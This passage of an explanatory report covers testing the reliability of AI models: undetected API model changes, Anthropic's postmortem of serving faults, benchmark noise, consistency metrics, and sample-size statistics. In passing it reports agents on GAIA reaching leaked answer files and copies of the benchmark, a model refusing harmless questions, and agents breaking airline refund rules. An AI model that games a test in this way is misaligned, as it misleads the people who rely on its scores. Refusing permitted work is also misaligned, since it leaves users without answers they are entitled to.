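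All nine providers examined offered dated or versioned names, which let customers avoid the most obvious changes. But none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. This seems to be a choice rather than a technical limit. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so a customer who has recorded the code can later check that the deployment has not changed.

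In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often undisclosed changes happen. They tracked 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider) for up to several months. Every hour they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Server load makes these probabilities vary, so they flagged only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above the usual level.

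They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which customers might expect to be more stable. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked. When they asked some of the other providers for an explanation, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

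The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it doesn't show whether answers got better or worse. One of the flagged changes was probably a superficial change in how the software cuts text into tokens. The method also requires a service that reveals its probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a popular gateway, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by searching for prompts on which the model is close to switching between answers, where even a tiny change to the model will show up in the output.

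Checks like these complement evaluation well because they cost so little. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks of one endpoint would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for hourly runs of a 100-question algebra test. The invoice company could keep such a check running and repeat its test on the 200 invoices when the check detected a change.

### Anthropic's three faults

Answers can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. In August 2025 users of Claude began to complain about its quality, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributed the problems to three faults in the systems that run the model.

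The earliest fault began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Another fault sometimes gave a high probability to absurd tokens, so someone who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the reply. The last fault was in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which could return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

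Batch-invariant code would probably have made the fault in the shortcut easier to find, because the results wouldn't have depended on traffic. It wouldn't have helped with the misrouted requests, because a deterministic model on the wrong server gives the same poor answer every time.

The episode also gives people a reason to trust evals less. Anthropic was already running benchmarks and safety evaluations and trying changes on small groups first, but it still missed the damage. It says its evaluations were too noisy, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls kept engineers from seeing many of the failed conversations. The problem would have been hard for almost any test to catch in its early stage. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and half of those fail as a result, the score falls by 0.4 points, well within the one-point gap that Lambert treats as noise.

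User reports prompted the investigation and helped isolate the faults. Anthropic then asked for more reports, but it also wrote more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the live service. Testing a separate copy of the model could not have caught the misrouting, because the model itself was working correctly.

### Telling a change from bad luck

Continuous testing has its own difficulty because scores move even when nothing has changed. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of about 100 short tasks that costs less than $50 to run. The tasks include naming a bird from a photograph, decoding a cipher and listing the stops between two stations. The researchers ran it at 2 a.m. each day from August 17 to August 31, 2026, although they tested the most expensive models less often. No model's score rose or fell steadily, but the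 scores moved enough to change the rankings. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on August 17 and lost to it on August 23 and 26.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may both improve and deteriorate after release. Their data can't establish this, because each model attempted each task only once on a given day, so chance can't be separated from real change. If a model always passes 60 tasks out of 100, always fails 20 and has an even chance on the other 20, its daily score will have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points even if the model never changes. Over the two weeks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. With a true gap of one point and that much random variation, the weaker of two models would score higher on roughly one day in three.

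A trial run in July produced a more suggestive case. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on July 26 and scored lower the next day. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had altered the model. The change could explain the drop, but a lower score often follows a record one by chance, and the announcement came two days after the drop.

Running each task several times every day would let the researchers compare the variation within a day with the variation between days. Determinism would help here, because if a model always gave the same answer to the same request, a single different answer would show that something in the system had changed.

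Bigger differences are easier to interpret. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a finding by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% that June. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that those were openly different versions. The finding is good evidence that a newer version can be worse at something, but it doesn't show that a model changed in secret.

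### How long a test result stays valid

Customers who rent a model will eventually have to replace it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name, and retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models, and plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. Both companies advise customers to try the replacement on their own tasks before they switch. Customers sometimes have to move their tests as well. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals dashboard and directed customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

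A company can avoid forced model replacements by running an open-weight model on its own machines. It then decides when the model changes, but its inputs can still change, for example when a supplier redesigns an invoice. A test result stays valid as long as the model, the software around it and the kind of requests stay about the same, so no one can guarantee that it will hold until a set date.

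Chauvin and colleagues found that rented models changed at a rate of 0.86 times a year per endpoint. If changes arrived at random at that rate, an endpoint would have roughly a 65% chance of going six months without one and a 42% chance of going a year. Rates vary by provider, from about two changes a year per endpoint at Fireworks to none at OpenAI, and some changes will be harmless. An old result is therefore still useful, but a company that relies on it for payments should check it again after any sign of change.

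*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends handling a new model like an update to any other software that a product depends on. An automatic gate runs the company's tests and blocks the update if the results fall below a set standard. This works only when the customer can choose when to switch, so it can't stop a silent change. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed regression set and also on a fresh set of requests that differ from the old ones. It defines a simple measure of drift between one version and the next:

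```
D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]
```

Here g is the type of outcome that a version chooses for request x, such as paying an invoice or sending it to a person. If the company runs both versions on its 200 invoices and ten get a different outcome, D is 5%. The new version isn't necessarily worse, since it may have been right to send those ten to a person. D also misses cases where both versions pay the invoice but read different totals, so the company has to score the totals separately. With a random reader, some of the ten might have changed between two runs of the same version. A deterministic reader would remove that doubt, but someone would still have to check the ten invoices and decide which version was right.

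## Whether more capable models are also more reliable

People who expect AI systems to need less testing as they improve usually assume that more capable models are also more reliable. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is able to do, across repeated runs and small changes in the request. If a system reads a smudged invoice total correctly once, it is capable of reading it, but the accounts department needs it to succeed on every run, even when the supplier prints "amount payable" instead of "total due".

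Whether more capable models are also more reliable seems to depend on how close they already are to perfect accuracy. Researchers at Princeton University found that between early 2024 and mid-2026, agents became far more accurate but only slightly more reliable. On a November 2026 Google benchmark of easy questions, the most accurate models were almost always the most reliable too, though even the best one failed some questions every time.

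### How the Princeton researchers separated reliability from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, run code or open files, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service test by Yao and colleagues in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

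Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, the researchers had GPT-4o reword the instructions as if typed in a hurry. They also made tools fail at random and changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

From all this they calculated twelve scores in four groups, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

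- Consistency is whether repeated runs reach the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness is how much of its normal accuracy an agent keeps when the wording, the tools or the data formats change.
- Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is more confident when it is right.
- Safety is how often an agent breaks a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm that could do.

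The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The most important part of consistency is whether an agent succeeds every time or only sometimes. The formula for this outcome consistency is short:

```
outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²
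```

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. If an agent moves a passenger to the right flight on four attempts out of five, p is 0.8 and the task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes out of five score 0.04. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because the formula measures only whether the attempts have the same outcome. The reasoning is that if an agent always fails at the same tasks, a company can give those tasks to a person.

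The first public version of the study used a formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, four readers noticed the mistake, so the consistency range of 30 to 75% that circulated with that version is out of date. The corrected formula gives slightly high scores when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score zero, but with five attempts per task it would score 0.20 on average, because five attempts can't split evenly.

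### Which kinds of reliability improved

Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability rose moderately over time on τ-bench but barely rose on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

Two of the project's results pages, Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show how uneven the progress was. Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, in March 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a leading model, in April 2026, so the comparison reflects size as well as age.

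| Measure on τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Tasks with no broken rule | 36% | 94% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 |

More than four-fifths of the rise in overall reliability came from predictability, and part of that is accuracy counted a second time. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its predictability therefore equals its accuracy. Its predictability score could rise from 0.2 to 0.8 just because it got more tasks right, even though its confidence became no better at distinguishing successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence across the agents on τ-bench, so this effect is probably large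 there.

They also split predictability into two abilities. Calibration means an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time, and it improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination means an agent is more confident about its successes than its failures, and on GAIA it stagnated or got worse. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the tracker's page on GAIA, lists the most accurate agent at 79.2%. Given one random success and one random failure, that agent was more confident about the success only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent with 25.7% accuracy did so 76% of the time. A company that wanted its invoice reader to pass doubtful pages to a clerk would get little help from the more accurate agent's confidence.

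The newest models also broke far fewer of the airline's rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. These figures come from a model judge, GPT-4o, so they are less certain than scores based on the airline's database.

Consistency changed least. On GAIA, the most accurate agent and the least accurate one, at 12.9%, both had an outcome consistency of 0.84, although one mostly succeeded and the other mostly failed. For the most accurate agent, 0.84 means that between a sixth and a quarter of the tasks gave mixed results. The share is a sixth if every mixed task split three to two, and a quarter if every one split four to one.

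Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to do a task and so varies more between runs. That variation would matter less if the different ways all worked, but a third of their consistency score depends on whether the agent takes the same steps. They accept that some users will want to leave this part of the score out. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models and found that the choice and order of tools predicted success, while variation in the details passed to those tools did no measurable harm.

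The overall reliability scale also makes progress look smaller than it might on another measure. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and even the weakest agents scored at least 0.84 on it, so that part had little room to rise. The most reliable agent fell 0.13 short of a perfect reliability score, 58% less than the least reliable agent's shortfall of 0.31. The share of tasks it got wrong was 70% lower. Measured this way, reliability lagged only slightly behind accuracy.

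### Reworded questions and broken tools

Agents that were otherwise robust had the most trouble with rewording. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy when GPT-4o rewrote the questions with typos, abbreviations and missing words. The most accurate agent kept 88%, so its score fell from about 79% to about 70%. One rewritten question, about the population of Paris, ended with "latest census pls", a change a person would hardly notice.

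Rewording the requests in τ-bench had very little effect on most of the leading models. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has only a few actions to choose from, so it usually takes the same action even if it slightly misreads a request. On the open web, the same misreading can start a different search, and every later step then builds on that search. An agent that handles rewording well in a controlled test may therefore do worse in a less restricted job.

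Agents seemed to cope much better with broken tools, and most kept nearly all their accuracy. But the test was probably too easy. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault. When a fault occurs, the test software tries to recover up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, before it shows the agent an error. All three tries fail about one time in ten, so the agent would see an error on only about 2% of its calls. The researchers acknowledge that their changes covered only some of the disruptions agents meet in real use.

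### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks. Other researchers found that 24 of them had faults such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy for all agents. Calibration improved even more clearly, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably change. An agent that gives the right answer five times to a task with a wrong key is marked wrong each time, which counts as perfect consistency.

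Each of the 26 tasks in the smaller set accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy, so a difference of a few points between two agents on τ-bench means very little.

In GAIA, the researchers found that agents could reach the correct answers in a file stored next to the question, and some went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked these routes for the final version. Faults in a harness can also make a capable model look unreliable. The researchers discovered that theirs was missing a piece of software, which had made agents fail every task with an Excel file.

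The study also used only one harness for each benchmark. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that switching harnesses drastically changed Claude Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark. So the small gains in reliability are well supported for these agents on these two benchmarks, but they may not hold for agents in general.

### Easy questions, asked 16 times

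Kelly and colleagues at Google measured reliability on much simpler work. In one question from the benchmark Humanity's First Exam, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that aren't steaming. The benchmark has 136 families of four questions. Each family contains an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout. The 18 models answered without tools. As before, the family score is the chance that all 16 attempts succeed.

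These prompts are harder for models than a random selection of easy questions, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had failed. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a model fails in everyday use. Google's researchers used a Gemini model as the grader, but OpenAI's models took the top two places, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

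Small error rates add up quickly when every attempt has to succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that n in a row succeed is p^n. An invoice reader that gets each field right 99% of the time will get all ten fields on an invoice right about 90% of the time. An agent that has the same success rate at each of 100 steps and can't correct its mistakes will finish without an error only 37% of the time.

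The table applies this formula to five of the models and compares the result with what Kelly and colleagues found.

| Model | One attempt succeeds | All 16 would succeed if independent | All 16 succeed, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
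| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by 6.6 points on single attempts, but by 29.4 points when all 16 attempts have to succeed. Refusals explain part of this. Opus 5.5 declined to answer on 1.6% of attempts, although the questions were harmless, and its family score would have been 67.4% without those refusals.

Every model did much better than it would have if its attempts were independent, because its failures cluster on particular prompts. This is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its failure rate of 2.2% matches that of a model that always fails 12 of the 544 prompts and always passes the rest. If those 12 prompts were in 12 different families, the other 124 families would be perfect, giving a family score of 91.2%, close to the measured 92.4%. Its pass@4 and pass^4 on single prompts were 97.9% and 97.5%, so very few prompts gave it mixed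 results.

Finding these failures requires testing the exact prompts that cause them, because results on similar prompts are a poor guide. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85% of the prompt families with any failure had failures on only one of their four prompts, and the model got the other three right on all six attempts. The original question was the most-failed prompt in about a quarter of the failing families, as expected by chance. A company that tests its invoice reader on one typical invoice from each supplier could therefore miss a slightly different invoice that the reader always gets wrong.

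Human intuition doesn't help much in finding such prompts. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on logic and arithmetic, while models did the reverse. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Someone who watches a model solve a hard logic puzzle may reasonably but wrongly expect it to be able to count the keys on a ring.

Some consistent failures may come from mistakes in the benchmark, as they did in τ-bench. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 check the failures, and it judged that only 3% of the answers marked wrong might be right, so most of the errors seem to be real. But that figure covers all 18 models, and the share could be higher for any one of them. GPT-6.2 Astra had only about a dozen failing prompts, so three wrong answer keys would account for a quarter of its failures.

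### How far accuracy makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues point out that two equally accurate models can differ in consistency, like the two invoice readers that both scored 50%. They agree that separate reliability tests would be pointless for a perfectly accurate model, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully say that it is certain of every answer. But they call this objection to testing "practically vacuous" for anything less than perfect accuracy, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

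Their formula suggests that high accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be, even when that accuracy is well short of perfect. The average of a set of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average, so an agent with overall accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 50% accuracy that minimum is zero, so accuracy places no limit on inconsistency. At 80% it is 0.36, and at GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% it is 0.91.

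The Princeton scores fit this pattern. The four most accurate agents had outcome consistencies of 0.81 to 0.87, while the other eleven scored between 0.55 and 0.80. The lowest score belonged to an agent that was right about half the time, and the least accurate agent, which was right 17% of the time, scored 0.80. An agent that fails at almost everything can't be very inconsistent. Its results become less consistent as it starts to succeed at some tasks some of the time, then more consistent again once it can do most of them. The slow progress in consistency over those 24 months may partly reflect models passing through this middle stage. If so, consistency should now improve faster.

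*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives some support to the view that reliability follows capability. It compared four models over 8,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent. Agents were right 82 to 87% of the time on tasks where they used no more than two different sequences of actions, compared with 41 to 65% where they used four or more. Easy tasks explain part of this, since they produce both correct answers and similar steps. On hard tasks, the relationship reversed for three of the four models, and agents that repeated the same steps were more often wrong.

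The late-2026 scores on Humanity's First Exam are better evidence for the same view. The 18 models rank in nearly the same order by single attempts as by families, with only two pairs of neighbours swapping places. Anyone choosing a model for this kind of question would learn almost as much from its accuracy alone. New versions also improved on both measures. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the share of single attempts that were right rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, and the family score rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 on single prompts was 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, and less than half a point for GPT-6.2 Astra.

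People may not be more reliable than this. Four people each tried the original questions without a calculator or other tools, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that stayed in the benchmark. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on single attempts. The comparison is rough because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved, and the models were also tested on the variants. A tired person probably wouldn't reach 92.4% on getting all 16 attempts right, though nobody measured this.

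A company still can't judge a model's reliability from accuracy alone. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single attempts. With that accuracy, its family score could have been about 70% if its failures had been scattered at random, or nearly 98% if they had all fallen in the same few families. Only repeated runs on related prompts could show that it was 92.4%. Those results are for the highest level of reasoning effort tested. At low effort, the model's accuracy fell by only three points, to 94.9%, but its family score fell to 74.3%. A company that chose the cheaper setting after looking only at accuracy would get more failures than it expected.

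Accuracy on harder work is also still far too low to show whether a model is consistent. GPT-6 Astra got 96.8% of single attempts right on Google's easy questions, but only 58% on the 507 business tasks. At 58%, the minimum outcome consistency is below 0.03, so the model could be almost perfectly consistent or almost completely erratic. Only the repeated runs showed that it was fairly consistent and that Kimi-K3 was not. The Princeton researchers are therefore right about work of this kind, but their reply is already weak for the simplest questions.

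There is also disagreement about how much accuracy is enough. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan listed reasons they might be wrong, including that people may tolerate unpredictable errors from an agent that is right 99% of the time. They doubted this for agents that act alone when the stakes are high, which they thought would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They also didn't believe a straight-line projection of their reliability scores, which would reach 100% in three years, because they expected the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

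Newer models have made some progress on that scale. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the failure rate on single attempts at Google's questions fell from 3.2% to 2.2%, and the share of families with at least one failure in 16 attempts fell from 16.6% to 7.6%. To reach 99.9% accuracy on these questions, GPT-6.2 Astra would have to cut its failure rate by a factor of 22. It may already be that accurate on ordinary requests, since Google's questions were selected because models had failed them.

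## How many tests a rare failure requires, and when testing stops paying

If GPT-6.2 Astra gets 99.9% of ordinary requests right, a test the size of Google's couldn't confirm it. Even a perfect score on 544 randomly chosen requests would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 180. The rarer failures are, the more tests it takes to show it, and eventually the tests cost more than the failures.

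### The rule of three

Suppose the invoice reader fails on a share p of all invoices. It reads one invoice correctly with probability 1 − p, and n invoices in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find how long a run of successes has to be before it means something, set that probability to 5% and solve for n:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p
```

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

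| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | 3/p |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |

After 299 correct readings in a row, the company can be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1%. Strictly, this means a reader with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule for side effects that nobody suffered during a trial. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the risk could still be as high as one in 1,000.

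These are the smallest tests that could work, because they assume a perfect result. If the reader makes one mistake, the company needs 473 trials instead of 299 to make the same claim. Even a reader that fails on 0.5% of invoices, half the 1% rate the company is trying to rule out, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 without an error. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 0.017%, nearly 60 times lower than 1%.

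### Similar invoices, missing invoices and mistaken graders

The rule requires independent trials, a sample that resembles real use, and a grader that makes no mistakes. Real tests usually lack at least one of these.

Trials aren't independent if many of them come from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with a small open model and a set of school maths problems that contains many versions of each template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored the model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten versions each. The usual 95% margin of error was the same width in both cases, so with ten templates it included the true score only about half the time.

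Survey statisticians have a formula for what such a sample is worth:

```
effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
```

Here m is the number of trials from each source, and ρ measures how alike results from the same source are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different sources) to 1 (identical). For the maths templates, ρ was about 0.74. If results for invoices from the same supplier were that alike, 200 invoices from ten suppliers would count as only 13 independent ones. For programming tasks from the same code repository, ρ was about 0.04, which would make the 200 invoices count as about 117. The company can estimate ρ from old results. For the programming tasks, Qiu found that data from ten earlier systems usually predicted the spread of a typical new system's scores to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

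An unrepresentative sample is harder to correct. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a program's reliability always depends on where people use it. For example, they note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose a company's old invoices are all printed, but 3% of next month's are handwritten, and its AI invoice reader fails on every handwritten one. The reader could read 30,000 old invoices correctly and still fail on 3% of the new ones.

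Mistakes by the grader matter more as failures become rarer. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation between the true failure rate and the rate that a grader reports:

```
reported rate = f + (t − f) × true rate
```

Suppose a model judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly marks 1% of correct answers as failures. The measured failure rate will be 1% for a perfect invoice reader and 1.09% for one that fails on 0.1% of invoices. If a grader instead raises no false alarms but misses half the failures, the company needs twice as many trials for the same assurance.

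Feng and colleagues correct for this by having people label a small set of answers, estimating t and f from those labels, and making the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty. Their main illustration uses 100 human labels and 10,000 from a model judge to test whether a failure rate is below 25%. But 100 human labels would be far too few to test for a rate of 0.1%. If f is 1%, estimating it from 100 correct answers gives a standard error of one percentage point, ten times the rate the company wants to measure. It might be better to have a person recheck the roughly 109 invoices in 10,000 that the judge flags. This would remove the false alarms but wouldn't find the failures the judge missed.

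### The error in a score

Most evaluations report a score rather than a run without failures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing its standard error too. For answers that are either right or wrong, the formula is the one that gave 1.7 points for a score of 94% on 200 invoices:

```
standard error = √( s × (1 − s) / n )
```

At a score of 99%, the standard error on 200 invoices falls to 0.7 percentage points. But the failure rate has fallen faster, from 6% to 1%, so the standard error has grown from 28% of the failure rate to 70%. The company would need about six times as many invoices to measure a 1% failure rate with the same relative precision as a 6% rate.

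The formula also breaks down near a perfect score. If the reader gets all 200 right, the standard error is zero, although the rule of three still allows a failure rate of about 1.5%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against using these error bars on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because the bars are usually much too small. Similar questions make them too small on larger tests as well. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once it allowed for the shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

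### Why repeat runs can't replace new questions

Running the same questions again is an easy way to get more data, but it helps less than it seems to. Repeated runs average out differences in how the model answers the same questions, but the score still depends on whether those questions happened to be easier or harder than another set would have been.

```
variance of the score = ( B + W / R ) / N
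```

N is the number of questions and R is the number of runs on each. B measures how much the chance of success differs between questions, and W measures how much the result varies between runs of the same question. More runs per question reduce only the W part, while more questions reduce both parts.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimated B and W for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, W was only about a third as large as B, so unlimited repeats would narrow the margin of error by just 14%. For the model whose answers varied most, the limit was 23%. The company could get the same 14% reduction by adding about a third more problems.

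Repeated runs are also easy to misuse. Treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent trials makes the margin of error about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct margins, Zhou and colleagues couldn't tell which was better in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, where answers vary less than they do at common higher settings. In an example from Miller, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so W is twice B and repeats could remove up to two-thirds of the variance. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a second run becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and that five runs are best when it costs between 70 and 90 runs.

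Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. Both models tend to struggle with the same ones, so much of the variation between questions cancels out, and most of what remains is variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern on most benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for an evaluator to tell them apart by total score. Comparing them question by question and averaging many runs lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

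For rare failures, though, repeating tests can be misleading. Suppose a system always misreads 5% of invoice layouts. If it is tested on 30 invoices with different layouts, there is a 21% chance that none will have a layout it misreads. It would then pass every time even if it read each invoice ten times, and the results would look like 300 successful trials. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on Google's questions were consistent failures of this kind.

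### Choosing between two models above 99%

Suppose the company is choosing between two readers. Reader A gets 99.5% of invoices right and reader B gets 99.8%, but nobody knows this yet. With 10,000 invoices a month, A would make about 50 mistakes and B about 20.

On the company's 200 test invoices, A will make one mistake on average and B will make 0.4. If their mistakes are unrelated, B will make fewer mistakes than A only about half the time. They will tie 36% of the time, and A will make fewer 15% of the time.

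Miller gives a formula for the size of test that would find a real difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist. With one run per invoice, it becomes:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²
```

Here d is the difference in accuracy, 0.003, and V is the variance of the difference between the two readers' results on one invoice. If their mistakes are unrelated, V is 0.005 × 0.995 + 0.002 × 0.998, or about 0.007, and n is about 6,100 invoices. If B fails only on invoices that A also gets wrong, V falls to about 0.003 and n to about 2,600.

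Much weaker readers would be far easier to compare. If A failed on 50% of invoices and B on 20%, A would still make two and a half times as many mistakes, but about 36 invoices would be enough to tell them apart.

Some methods of shrinking a test therefore stop working as models improve. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) showed that a model's score on the full MMLU could be predicted from 100 selected questions with an average error of under two points. That is accurate enough to separate a model at 70% from one at 80%, but two points is nearly seven times the gap between readers A and B.

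### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. With ten copies running day and night, engineers would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies, about 114 years.

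The same calculation is more encouraging for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. A flight computer might take in ten inputs a second, and a test that runs in real time can't go any faster. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day but could process ten a second during a test, the 114,000 years would shrink to 1.3 years, even with a single copy. An invoice reader is similar because it could go through years of invoices in a day. But Butler and Finelli also warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. To check an invoice reader's answers, somebody has to supply the correct totals.

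Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that if an engineer knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is about an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Likewise, after 10,000 correct invoices, there is about an even chance of at least one mistake in the next 10,000. To claim much higher reliability, the engineer must have had strong reasons to trust the program before the test began.

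The good record of a company's earlier models seems to support only modest claims about its next one, though people who expect the need for testing to fade might rely on it. Littlewood and Strigini came to the same view of a similar argument from a developer's past successes. They accepted that a good record is evidence, but thought it was limited, partly because nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. That problem seems just as serious for a new language model. A new version may also introduce new faults, so the company can't simply count the old version's successes as successes for the new one.

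They also described diminishing returns from fixing faults. In tests of a military-style command and control system, engineers repaired the software after each failure. By the 130th failure they had spent nearly 12 times as much testing time as by the 40th, but the expected time to the next failure was less than four times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so as engineers remove them, the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing each one prevents fewer failures.

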